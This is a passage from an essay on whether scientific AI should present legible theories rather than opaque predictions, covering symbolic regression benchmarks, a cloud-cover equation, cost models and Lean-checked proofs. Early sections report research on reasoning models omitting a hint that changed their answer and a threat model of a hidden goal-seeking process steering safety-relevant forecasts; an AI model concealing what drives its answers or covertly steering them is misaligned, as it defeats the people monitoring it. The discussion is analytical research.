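Fidelity can be measured sooner than accuracy. Anyone who can run the network can compare it with the formula immediately, while measuring accuracy on 120-millimetre storms requires waiting for such storms. But the comparison cannot show which of the two is right. Even perfect agreement does not prove that the network uses the formula, since two different calculations can agree on every input tested. If the loss of accuracy is acceptable, the surest way to base a prediction on a theory is to calculate it from the theory, without the network.

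A written rationale can fail differently, because a model may write it after choosing an answer or leave out what determined the choice. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. In the other cases, a reader could have checked every step of the reasoning without learning that a hint had changed the answer.

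These figures describe models from early 2025, and the test is hard on written reasoning because a hint supplies the answer, so the model does not need the steps it writes down. When a model can solve a problem only by writing out intermediate results, more of the answer has to depend on the text. But the concern remains with newer models. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

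### Opaque steps before the theory

Opaque steps earlier in the process can shape a theory even if it is readable and really produces the predictions. Suppose a program cleans the river data by deleting any reading that jumps by more than a metre in an hour, because such jumps usually mean a faulty sensor. It will also delete the start of every flash flood. A formula fitted to the remaining data could be short and causal, and a reader could check every term in it without discovering that flash floods are missing.

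The 2026 Scientist AI design labels records as facts or claims. If it labels a broken gauge's reading as a fact, later explanations may rely on that reading. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* assumes that nobody has selected the data to steer the system's conclusions, and does not analyse such attacks.

The choice among theories can also mislead readers. If a system tries 1,000 worthless formulas and each has a 1% chance of passing a test by luck, about ten will pass. A reader who sees one of the ten, with its test result, cannot tell from the formula that about 990 others failed. Bengio and colleagues also warn that the search in the 2025 design may find roughly the right theory but get details wrong, leaving small inconsistencies between its parts that a careful reader might notice. But if the search misses a good theory, readers cannot tell from the theories it does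 present.

Access to the raw data, a record of what the system deleted and how many theories it tried, and a test on data not used in the process would all help with these problems, while reading the result more closely would not. A legibility rule that requires only a readable theory would leave out the data, the record and the test.

### LawZero's reply

In both designs, Bengio's team addresses the worry about rationales composed afterwards with training that is meant to make explanations coherent. The 2025 paper proposes to score an explanation by the joint probability that all its statements are true. In the 2026 design, the Explainer's statements help to determine the answer, so training adjusts their probabilities when the answer is wrong. A rationale that sounds plausible but does not support its conclusion should therefore produce inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises.

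For example, suppose the system forecasts a 1% chance of a flood and explains that the soil is dry. The Predictor gives "the soil is dry" a probability of 90%. It puts the chance of a flood at 2% if the soil is dry and 60% if it is not. The forecast should then be:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60% = 7.8%

The dry case alone contributes 1.8%, so the statement cannot justify a forecast of 1%. Training would push the system to change the forecast or the probabilities behind it. When a language model writes its rationale in ordinary prose, there is no such calculation to check it against.

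A consistent explanation can still be wrong. Suppose the Predictor put the chance of a flood at 0.5% on dry soil and 5.5% on wet soil. The same sum would come to exactly 1%, so the explanation would be consistent, but it would be dangerously wrong if wet soil really leads to a flood 60% of the time. The team's defence is that the 5.5% must also agree with the records of past floods and with the Predictor's answers to related questions, so keeping it wrong would mean getting many other things wrong too. This is a good defence where the records are plentiful, but for a kind of flood that has never happened, there is much less to check the number against.

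An irrelevant statement can also pass a consistency check. Suppose the system explained its forecast by noting that the town clock is slow, and put the chance of a flood at 1% whether or not the clock was slow. Its probabilities would be consistent. The 2025 paper offers a partial remedy by training the system to look for short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of its prediction. The statement about the clock would not reduce it, and a reader who saw both conditional probabilities would notice that they were the same.

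### Beliefs that cannot be put into words

The network may still have learned something that no explanation mentions. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or how to make a model's outputs reflect what it internally treats as true when people can check only some of those outputs.

The 2026 design partly addresses the problem by separating facts from claims, so that a user can ask whether the soil is saturated instead of what a hydrologist would say about it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* claims this only for beliefs that the system can express in words. It concedes that the network's internal states could contain other beliefs that never appear in the Explainer's output, and that the problem is "not fully resolved". The Predictor might even have reached a conclusion internally without revealing it in its answers. The paper notes that this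 would not violate its definition of epistemic caution, which covers only the confidence of the answers the Predictor gives.

The team argues that its safety case does not need a full solution. In the worst case it considers, a goal-seeking process hidden in the network's weights gives coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. To cause a large disaster, the process would have to distort many risk estimates in a coordinated way. The team expects Predictors that do this to be very rare and training not to favour them.

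Even if that argument succeeds, it does not establish whether a particular explanation is correct. The paper explicitly excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. An explanation of tonight's flood risk that omits something the network detected but could not express may be such a mistake. The town could flood without any part of the system having planned it. To check this kind of explanation, the engineer needs a source that does not go through the Explainer, such as a gauge upstream.

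### Illusions of understanding

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn more broadly that scientists who rely on AI tools may believe they understand the world better than they do. These scientists may mistake a tool's ability to predict something for their own ability to explain it. They may think they are considering every plausible hypothesis, rather than only those the tool can test. They may also treat the tool as having no point of view, although it inherits one from its data and its makers.

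Legible theories could make the first of these illusions worse. Readers can easily feel that they understand a short equation or a list of reasons, while few people believe they understand a network with 109 million parameters. The experiments give this some support. In the first apartment study, people who saw the two-feature model's weights were slightly more confident that the model was right than people who saw the eight-feature black box (by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale), though the difference was not significant when the researchers repeated the study. The study by Lim and colleagues gives stronger evidence, because people preferred formats that did not help them check.

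The best reply is that other people can test whether a reader understands a legible theory. They can ask the reader to work out what the theory predicts in a new case, or what would change if one part of it were false. They can't test a reader's understanding of an opaque predictor this way. Overconfidence is also common with human-written theories, and scientists have always relied on instruments and results that they could not fully explain. If they refused readable theories from AI, they would be left relying on predictions they understood even less.

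This is a good reply to the first illusion, provided the test is hard enough. The apartment buyers would have passed an easy test, since they could predict the model's output. A better test would ask readers to name a case where the theory should fail, as the researchers did when they invented an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom. The reply is weaker against the narrowing of hypotheses, because a scientist can understand a theory well, including where it fails, and still not know which rival theories the system could not express.

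## What a legible theory costs in accuracy and effort

A theory that readers can check well may still predict less accurately than a neural network. It also takes computation to find and experts' time to judge. Researchers often measure the lost accuracy and sometimes the computation, but they seldom report the experts' time.

### The accuracy-complexity frontier

Suppose researchers fit many models to the same data and record the error and complexity of each. For any limit k on complexity, the cost in accuracy depends on

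E(k) = the lowest error of any model whose complexity is at most k

Plotting E(k), the lowest error of any model with complexity at most k, against k gives the accuracy-complexity frontier. *Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value* (Beucler, Grundner and colleagues, 2024) defines this frontier as the set of models that no other model beats on error or complexity without doing worse on the other. The curve never rises as k grows, because a higher limit still permits all the simpler models. The accuracy lost by requiring a legible theory is E(k) at the greatest complexity a reader can follow, minus the lowest error of any model.

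If prediction error drops steeply as models become more complex and then levels off, a short theory is almost as accurate as a complex model. But if error keeps falling well after the models become too complex for anyone to read, requiring a readable theory sacrifices much more accuracy.

In practice, the frontier includes only the models that somebody has tried, so a better search could lower it. Researchers also have no agreed measure of complexity. Beucler and colleagues mostly count adjustable parameters, so ax and sin(exp(ax)) count as equally complex.

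### The price of a readable equation for clouds

Climate models typically divide the atmosphere into cells 50 to 100 kilometres wide. These cells are too large to represent individual clouds, so the models need a rule that estimates each cell's cloud cover from its average humidity, temperature and similar quantities. In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023) looked for a better rule in the output of simulations with a grid of about 2.5 kilometres. They fitted traditional formulas, polynomials, neural networks and equations from symbolic regression, then compared them on periods not used for training.

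The table shows part of their frontier. The typical error is the root mean squared error, in percentage points of cloud cover. The networks' parameter counts are estimates based on their layer sizes.

| Model | Adjustable parameters | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | 9 | 159.8 | 12.6 |
| Equation | 10 | 107.0 | 10.3 |
| Equation they chose | 11 | 104.0 | 10.2 |
| Network with 10 inputs | about 9,000 | 34.6 | 5.9 |
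| Network with 24 inputs | about 10,000 | 30.5 | 5.5 |

Adding a tenth parameter cuts the squared error by a third, but adding an eleventh cuts it by only 3%. Going from 11 parameters to about 10,000 removes 71% of the remaining squared error. On this frontier, requiring a readable equation adds about 73 units of squared error, which raises the typical error from 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points.

Grundner and colleagues describe the equation's performance as comparable to that of neural networks. This seems reasonable if the measure is R², which is 0.94 for the equation and about 0.98 for the largest network. But the equation's squared error is more than three times as large, so anyone reporting the accuracy lost by using a legible equation should give the squared error as well as R².

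Part of the gap exists because the equation uses only five inputs. A network with the same five inputs had an R² of 0.962, which implies a squared error of about 66. So roughly half of the gap (38 of the 73 units) comes from the equation's form, and the rest comes from the inputs it leaves out. Some of those inputs are missing because the symbolic regression program used only five or six, however many the researchers offered.

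In return, the researchers got an equation they could repair. It adds up three parts, one for humidity and temperature, one for how humidity changes with height, and one for cloud water and ice. They examined the first part and found that in dry air at average temperatures, the equation predicted more cloud as the air became drier. They corrected this by setting a minimum value for humidity, which affected about 1% of cases and did not reduce accuracy. The 24-input network made a similar mistake at humidities above 95%, which the researchers note would be difficult to fix in the same way.

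### How often a search finds the right formula

The cloud study cannot establish whether a better short equation exists. Benchmarks with known answers are useful here because each problem has a correct short formula. If a program misses the formula, the cause is the search or the data.

The best-known benchmark for symbolic regression is SRBench. Its original version had 130 problems with a known formula and 122 without one, according to *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025). Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) updated it in *Call for Action*, running each of 25 methods 30 times on each of 24 datasets. Half the datasets are ordinary tables with no known formula. The other half come from well-known empirical and physical laws, some with the original measurements.

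Only one method recovered Henrietta Leavitt's law, which relates the brightness of certain stars to their pulsation period. For almost every problem, no method found a formula that was smaller than the accepted one without being less accurate, or more accurate without being larger.

Kepler's third law shows how a formula can fit well and still be wrong. The data cover six planets, and Aldeia and colleagues rescaled the orbital period T and the orbit's size a before the search. The result closest to Kepler's law in size and accuracy was

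T = 1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78

Its R² is 1.00 to two decimal places. But tanh levels off, so the formula implies that all planets beyond a certain distance take about the same time to orbit the Sun, whereas under Kepler's law the orbital period keeps increasing with distance. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) likewise concludes that symbolic regression methods can produce small, accurate formulas that miss the underlying equation.

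A more recent benchmark measures fit and recovery separately. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SymbolicArena*, collected 664 problems with known formulas and selected 50 that gave similar rankings of methods. They ran 15 methods three times on each, for up to three hours per run. The table shows five of the methods, with scores out of 100.

| Method | Kind of search | Fit to test data | Match to true formula | Stability between runs |
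|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMCTS | Structured | 77.9 | 42.2 | 23.3 |
| PySR | Evolutionary | 70.3 | 44.6 | 31.0 |
| FePySR | Hybrid | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.5 |
| DrSR | With a language model | 41.9 | 39.5 | 10.9 |
| LLM-SR | With a language model | 42.6 | 35.9 | 17.7 |

The fit score rises by about 7 points each time the error falls by a factor of ten. A formula gets full marks for matching if the language model Opus 5 judges it equivalent to the true one, and at most half marks otherwise. A method's matching score is therefore an upper limit on the share of formulas it recovered. FePySR had the highest matching score of the 15 methods, so none recovered more than 48% of the formulas. The method with the best fit, iMCTS, recovered at most 42%.

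Language models have read a lot of science, which might help them do better but also lets them recall a textbook formula without discovering anything. LLM-SRBench, a 2025 benchmark, is meant to prevent that. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes its two parts. In 111 problems, the designers rearranged a known equation to solve for a different variable. The other 128 are synthetic and mix familiar terms with invented ones.

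The results so far are poor. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports that the methods it tested recovered the correct formula in fewer than 10% of cases. Predictions are easier to get right than formulas, but the success rate depends heavily on the error allowed. In one comparison in *RISR* (2026), LLM-SR met a 1% error tolerance on 36% of the science problems and a 0.1% tolerance on 14%. A language model searching for formulas without the rest of the RISR system met the 1% tolerance on about 8% of problems and the 0.1% tolerance on none.

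Success also varies by subject. In *L2G-SR* (2026), LLM-SR met the 1% standard on 60% of problems in materials science, 17% in chemistry, 13% in biology and 7% in physics. These tests used a model with 8 billion parameters, and *RISR* used one with 30 billion. Both are small by 2026 standards, so the figures may understate what the leading systems can do.

### When a simple model is just as accurate

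Wetzel and colleagues state the usual view that simpler models can capture only relatively simple relations. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people often assume a loss of accuracy that does not exist, and that they should look for a readable model before settling for an opaque one. Her argument is about all the models that do nearly as well as the best:

Rashomon set = all models with error ≤ (lowest error + ε)

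The Rashomon set is the set of models whose error is within ε of the best model's, where ε is a difference small enough to ignore. It is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Many different models often fit limited data about equally well, so the set can be large. The larger and more varied it is, the more likely it is to include a simple model.

The cloud study partly supports her, because among its five most accurate equations, the simpler ones were about as accurate as the more complex ones. The five had between 10 and 19 parameters, but their squared errors all fell between 104 and 107, and the equation with 19 parameters was slightly less accurate than the one with 11.

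But none of them is nearly as accurate as the best network. That network's Rashomon set would include the chosen equation only if ε were at least 73, more than twice the network's own error. Rudin expects simple models to do well on structured data with meaningful variables, and the cloud data fit that description. Her argument probably also requires that a few variables carry most of the information and that their effects combine in a simple way.

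Some tables do meet this condition. Before choosing their 12 tables, Aldeia and colleagues excluded any on which plain linear regression achieved an R² above 0.99. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to separate good methods from bad ones, but it removes the cases that most favour Rudin. All 25 methods also produce formulas, so the results do not measure how much accuracy readable models lose to opaque ones on tables in general.

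Rudin's argument is weakest for images and sound. Rowan and Doostan name image and speech recognition among the tasks where nobody could write out explicit rules. A single pixel means nothing without the pixels around it, so even a short formula of pixel values would be hard to interpret. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, mention networks whose last layer compares an input with typical examples. A reader can look at those examples, but how the network judges similarity remains opaque.

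In systems with many interacting parts, a simple, legible model is sometimes accurate enough and sometimes not. Beucler and colleagues trained models to calculate how sunlight heats 127 levels of the atmosphere. Under a clear sky, even linear regression gave credible results, but the simple models failed when there were several layers of cloud, because light scatters between the layers. The successful networks linked distant levels. One passed information up and down the column, much as light travels, and matched larger networks with a fraction of their parameters. Although it is still a network, a physicist would recognise why it has that structure.

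In this case, physicists already have a legible, accurate theory. They can use it to calculate the absorption of light wavelength by wavelength, but the computation takes too long for routine forecasts.

A simple model that fits badly can also mislead its readers. Allen and colleagues point out that the coefficients of a linear regression are a good guide to which variables matter only if the true relationship is roughly linear. In the cloud data, Beucler and colleagues found that a linear model with four inputs gave the effect of humidity at higher altitudes the wrong sign.

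Equally accurate equations in a large Rashomon set may suggest different explanations, so Beucler and colleagues look for features that several equations share. Equations from two different programs both made cloud cover more sensitive to ice than to liquid water. The researchers traced this to how ice and water are distributed within a cell, which is a better reason to believe the result than either equation's accuracy.

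### Why average error misleads

All the errors in the cloud frontier are averages, which give common cases the most weight. Suppose a river floods on 1% of days. A network has a squared error of 4 on ordinary days and 900 on flood days, while a theory has squared errors of 10 and 400.

Network: 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 900 = 12.96

Theory: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 400 = 13.90

The theory is 7% worse than the network on average, but its squared error on flood days is less than half as large. If the town wants forecasts to prepare for floods, it should prefer the theory.

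Grundner and colleagues compared their equation with a six-input network on four types of cloud, and neither was better on all of them. For low, dense stratus clouds, the equation reproduced the spread of cloud cover better than the network did. For thin, high cirrus clouds, the equation predicted too little cloud, and its predicted distribution was more than twice as far from the true one as the network's. But when measured by R², the equation did better on cirrus than on any other type, because cloud cover varies so much there.

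They also tried a separate equation for each type of cloud. This improved the distribution for cirrus but raised the overall squared error from 104 to 113 and the number of parameters from 11 to 33. They kept the single equation, which also avoided sudden jumps at the boundaries between cloud types. Someone who mainly needed to predict cirrus might reasonably have chosen the separate equations.

Whether the equation or the neural networks are more accurate can also depend on how much new data is available. Grundner and colleagues took models trained on the simulations and retuned them for ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based partly on observations. All of them did badly before retuning. After retuning on a single column of the atmosphere at a single time, the equation had a median squared error of 148, compared with 200 for the best networks. With a year of data, those networks overtook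 it by about 35 units. This tests how quickly a model adapts, not how well it predicts conditions that neither dataset covers.

### Search, computation and expert time

Finding an equation is an NP-hard problem, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Researchers set a time limit and accept the best formula found by then. Aldeia and colleagues allowed up to six hours to tune each method's settings and one hour to run it. They estimate that the whole benchmark would take a single processor core about one year and ten months, which is practical for a research group with a cluster.

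The cloud equation took less effort. Each run of the program that found it lasted about eight hours, and the searches together produced some 600 candidate equations. But Grundner and colleagues had first trained a series of networks to work out which inputs mattered, so the search added to the computation already used for opaque models. Where a network is needed to find the theory, a legibility rule saves none of the computation an opaque prediction would have required.

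The search still left the experts with hundreds of equations. Grundner and colleagues kept those with an R² above 0.9 that they considered interpretable and that met most of seven physical requirements. One requirement was that cloud cover should not fall when humidity rises. Once an expert has written such a requirement, a program can test every equation against it, but a person still has to decide whether an equation makes sense and explain its terms.

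Neither cloud paper reports how many hours this work took. If an expert spent ten minutes on each of 600 equations, the first pass would take 100 hours, but the ten minutes is a guess. Zhou and colleagues measured how many seconds readers spent on solutions to school mathematics problems, but those times are a poor guide to how long it takes to review a new scientific theory. Runtime figures also leave out labour such as debugging, which Aldeia and colleagues had to do for most of the methods they tested.

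Reviewers may also have to repeat their work if a new search returns a different formula, since the previous review may no longer apply. PySR, the program that found the cloud equation, scored only 31 out of 100 on Zhang and colleagues' measure of stability, which combines how consistent a method's predictions and formulas are between runs with how often it produces a valid result.

The researchers avoided this with the cloud equation on the second dataset by retuning its coefficients and keeping its form, so most of their analysis still held. A Scientist AI built to the 2026 design would not avoid it by default, because its Explainer generates new statements for each question. Every protected answer would need its own review unless those statements draw on theories that experts have already checked.

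## Deciding which outputs need a theory

Experts cannot review a theory for every output, so selective legibility needs a way to pick out the outputs that require one. Duede thinks opacity causes trouble mainly when a network's output is itself the finding, and relies on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between discovery (how scientists come up with a claim) and justification (why anyone should believe it). If an output only suggests what to investigate, its opacity does little harm, because scientists will justify whatever they find in some other way.

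### Networks that only suggest where to look

Duede's main example is the network that predicted a property of knots from their geometry. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however someone bends or stretches the loop without cutting it. Some invariants describe the geometry of the space around the knot, while others, such as a whole number called the signature, are algebraic. Mathematicians had imagined that the two kinds were connected, but the idea was too vague to state as a conjecture.

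They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric invariants. Its 78% accuracy was far better than guessing, which was good reason to think the two were connected. They then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each input, and three stood out: the longitudinal translation, λ, and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation, μ. Roughly, μ and λ describe a tube around the knot, with μ measured around the strand and λ along it.

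The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the knot's natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ, and conjectured a relation between the slope and the signature. They constructed unusual knots to test the conjecture, found some that violated it, and revised it into a theorem that they could prove:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) × inj(K)^(−3)

Here σ(K) is the signature of the knot K, vol(K) is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj(K) measures how narrow that space gets. The constant c is the same for every knot the theorem covers. The theorem limits how far twice the signature can be from the slope, and the limit is tighter when the volume is small and the space has no very narrow parts.

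The theorem would still be true if the network had been right only 60% of the time. Duede answers the objection that ranking the inputs already interpreted the network, arguing that the inputs were never opaque and that the mathematicians could have found the same three more slowly by trying different combinations.

His second case is predicting where aftershocks follow a large earthquake. The best existing theory had an AUC of 0.583, and an opaque network reached 0.85. (AUC is the probability that a model scores a random place that had an aftershock higher than a random place that did not, so guessing gives 0.5.) Scientists compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found that three measures of stress, which geophysicists had not considered relevant, explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. A theory that includes these measures still has to fit the evidence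 from earthquakes, whatever the network predicted.

The argument does not cover outputs that people use directly, and Duede gives protein folding as an example. A biologist who uses a predicted protein structure to decide which part of the protein to study in the laboratory is treating the prediction as a suggestion. If she designs a drug to fit the structure without checking it, she is treating the same prediction as a finding.

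Duede thinks that a good record on test data typically falls short of what most disciplines require of a finding. This seems too strict as a general rule. Thousands of correct predictions for similar proteins are decent evidence that the next prediction will be correct, and whether that evidence is enough should depend on the consequences of an error.

### Where physicists accept opaque models

Physicists already use opaque networks at many points between raw data and a published claim. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) reviews this work in particle physics, astrophysics and cosmology, and argues that the checks a model needs depend on where physicists use it.

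Some errors only increase the amount of data needed. At a particle collider, a program may sort sprays of particles, called jets, by what probably produced them. If it recognises 60% of the interesting jets instead of 80%, physicists need about a third more data to collect the same number, but their conclusion is still valid if they account for the 60%. However, if the program misses more jets when many collisions happen at once, and the simulation used to measure its efficiency gets this effect wrong, the physicists' correction will also be wrong, and more data will not remove the bias.

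Grosso and colleagues consider explanations optional for fast simulation. Simulating one collision in a detector in detail takes 1 to 10 seconds, and an analysis may need one to ten billion simulations. Even the low end of both ranges would take a single processor about 32 years. Generative networks can produce similar data 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Nobody needs to know why a network produced a particular collision, as long as the whole set has the right distributions and correlations and changes correctly when the conditions change. Physicists can correct some biases using independent data, but they must include the remaining uncertainty in their results.

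Grosso and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty in the data from uncertainty about the network. Physicists must always carry uncertainty in the data, such as detector noise, through to the final result. They need to estimate uncertainty about the network only if the network is part of the statistical model behind a claim or replaces a physical simulation that the claim relies on.

Anomaly detection requires more explanation. Physicists use a network to look for collisions that don't fit known physics, without a specific theory of what they might find. The network can be opaque if they use it only to choose what to study, and then test any resulting hypothesis on new data. But if it finds an excess of strange collisions that is too large to be chance, they need to know what makes those collisions strange. Otherwise, they can't tell new physics from a faulty detector, or design a better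 search.

Physicists also need to understand systems that make decisions during an experiment. The Large Hadron Collider produces 40 million collisions per second, and an automatic trigger has microseconds to choose which ones to keep. Physicists don't need an explanation for each choice, but they must understand the overall strategy well enough to know what kinds of collisions it discards, because they can't recover those collisions later.

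Grosso and colleagues do not report testing whether following these recommendations leads to fewer false discoveries. Their field, collider physics, is also unusual because researchers can repeat a measurement millions of times and rehearse an entire analysis on simulated data where they know the right answer. A hydrologist studying one river, by contrast, may wait decades for a large flood.

### Five questions about an output

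A scientist AI would answer questions from hydrologists and drug designers as well as physicists, so a rule for it should take account of what people will do with its answers. Five questions cover most of what matters:

- How costly would an error be?
- Could people reverse the decision if the output turned out to be wrong?
- Is there a cheap independent check, meaning a test that does not rely on the model?
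- Is the query within the range of conditions in which people have tested the model?
- Must other people be able to contest the output?

An output needs a theory if other people must be able to contest it, or if the query is outside the tested range and nobody can check the output before using it. Either condition is enough, so adding the answers up into a score would be a mistake. In the remaining cases, the decision depends on whether a theory is worth the effort. It is most worthwhile when errors do serious harm and are hard to undo, and there is no easy check.

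The table applies the questions to some examples.

| Output | Costly error? | Reversible? | Cheap check? | Tested range? | Open to dispute? | Theory required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 500 dyes to test for fading | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Simulated collisions for an analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Protein structure for designing a drug | Yes | Until patients take the drug | Yes | Yes | No | Not if a laboratory confirms the structure |
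| Flood map that stops people building homes | Yes | Slowly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forecast for opening dam gates in a record storm | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Someone has to answer these questions before the system releases an output, but its use may change later. A chemist might ask for a dye for curtains, and a colleague might later put it in food. An opaque output should therefore carry a record of the use it was approved for, so that the colleague knows to answer the questions again.

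### The cost of errors that nobody catches

For cases that come down to cost, a simple model helps to show when a theory is worth having. The model and its numbers are only an illustration and do not come from Duede or the physicists. It requires a theory when:

L × [e_o(1 − d_o) − e_t(1 − d_t)] > C

The error rate is e, and d is the probability that someone catches an error before the output is used. The product e(1 − d) is therefore the probability that an output is wrong and nobody catches it in time. L is the loss from such an error. The subscripts o and t stand for the opaque prediction and the theory, and C is the extra cost per output of finding and reviewing the theory.

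Suppose an uncaught error costs $10 million, the opaque network is wrong 2% of the time, and the theory is wrong 4% of the time. The table shows how much the theory saves, before subtracting C.

| Situation | Errors caught, opaque | Errors caught, theory | Uncaught errors, opaque | Uncaught errors, theory | Saving per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers check the theory well | 10% | 70% | 1.80% | 1.20% | $60,000 |
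| Readers check the theory badly | 10% | 10% | 1.80% | 3.60% | −$180,000 |
| A good laboratory test is available | 95% | 98% | 0.10% | 0.08% | $2,000 |

A theory is safer than an opaque prediction when readers check it well, even though it is wrong twice as often. But readers have to catch more than 55% of the theory's errors for it to save any money, and the apartment-price experiments are a reason not to assume they will. If they catch only 10%, requiring a theory costs an extra $180,000 per output. A good laboratory test exposes almost all errors with or without a theory, so the theory adds very little when such a test is available.

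Now suppose the theory takes 100 hours of experts' time at $200 an hour, or $20,000. It is worth this price when readers check well and no laboratory test exists, but not when the test is available. But if the same theory supports 100 outputs, it costs only $200 per output and is worth having even with the test. This favours reviewing a few general theories over reviewing a new explanation for every answer.

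L is smaller when people can reverse a decision. If they can undo nine-tenths of the damage, L falls to $1 million, and the saving when readers check well falls from $60,000 to $6,000. The formula leaves out the cost of readers rejecting sound theories. If they reject 10% of sound theories and each delay costs $50,000, the saving falls by another $4,800 per output.

The formula also treats each error as a separate event, but if 1,000 towns use the same flood network, one flaw could affect all of them in the same storm. It requires known error rates, which are rarely available outside the tested range. It has no term for people's need to contest a decision, so it should apply only to outputs that nobody else needs to dispute.

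### What can replace a theory

An experiment is the most direct substitute for a readable theory. If a network predicts that a compound kills a bacterium, a laboratory can test the compound on the bacterium. The result then justifies the claim, and the prediction serves only as a suggestion of what to test.

How much a passed test proves depends on how many candidates were good to begin with. Suppose a network proposes 1,000 compounds, of which only 100 work, and a test passes all the working compounds and 5% of the rest. Of the 145 that pass, 45 (31%) don't work. A second independent test of the same quality would leave about two useless compounds among 102. One such test may therefore be enough for a predictor that is seldom wrong, but a search in which most candidates fail may need two.

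Held-out tests compare many predictions with data not used to build the model. Engineering researchers distinguish two uses of such tests. Verification shows that a model solves its equations correctly, and validation shows that it matches the real system well enough for its purpose (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025, *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*).

Their running example is the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. A network learns from simulations how the thickness of the ice and the friction beneath it determine the glacier's speed. Researchers then adjust the friction until the network's output matches measured surface speeds. To validate the model, they need different data, such as how quickly the grounding line (where the ice leaves the ground and starts to float) has moved in recent years. Testing the model on a randomly chosen set of simulations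 held out from training would not be enough, because they would cover only the same conditions as the rest.

A good held-out test can justify using an opaque model without a theory, but only for cases like those in the test. The same limit applies to any statistical guarantee based on the test.

Mathematics has a much stronger check. A person or an AI system can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the ones before. Unlike a formula that fits some data, a proof cannot pass this check by luck, so it doesn't matter how many failed attempts came before it. Grosso and colleagues point out that physics has no equivalent of Lean, because the correctness of an analysis is probabilistic and often clear only in hindsight.

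### Proofs that a computer can check but people can't easily read

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean versions of many of the proofs and promised more as the company obtained them. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 42% of the results, or about 156 of the 372, have a complete Lean proof.

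The other results depend on people reading them to check for errors. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors, and problems appeared almost immediately. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

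These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but that is not a reliable error rate because mathematicians had hardly begun to read the rest. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the manuscripts without Lean proofs, which are the majority.

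The quality of the writing varies a great deal. The mathematician Melissa Lee said a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems, and Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Hector Pasten, in Chile, found that the manuscripts he looked at cited other people's work better. The quality of the writing doesn't determine whether a result is true, because a computer can confirm a proof that nobody understands and a clearly written proof can contain a wrong sign.

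Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. This fits the rule well, because the company could present results with complete Lean proofs as theorems, once someone had confirmed that the proofs established the right statements, and offer the others as suggestions for mathematicians to investigate. A smaller release is also easier to vouch for. For *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI helped to formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

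Even so, a mathematician may want more from a proof than assurance that a theorem is true. To use its method on another problem, she has to understand it. The five questions don't cover this, because they are about the harm from errors and the need to contest decisions. A society that also wanted understanding would have to ask for readable proofs of the results it cared about most, even after a computer had checked them.

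### When a check tests the wrong thing

Lean checks a proof of the statement as someone wrote it in Lean, which may not be the statement people care about. For example, an unsolved conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writes this in Lean with a faulty definition of "prime" that includes every odd number. The proof is then trivial, because any even number n is the sum of 1 and n − 1, which are both odd. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the original conjecture would still be unsolved.

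According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed as of 10 October that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. In September, before that release, OpenAI had announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the paper did not match the Lean code. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If they are right, the problem is solved, but the Lean code doesn't support the argument in the paper that mathematicians have been trying to follow.

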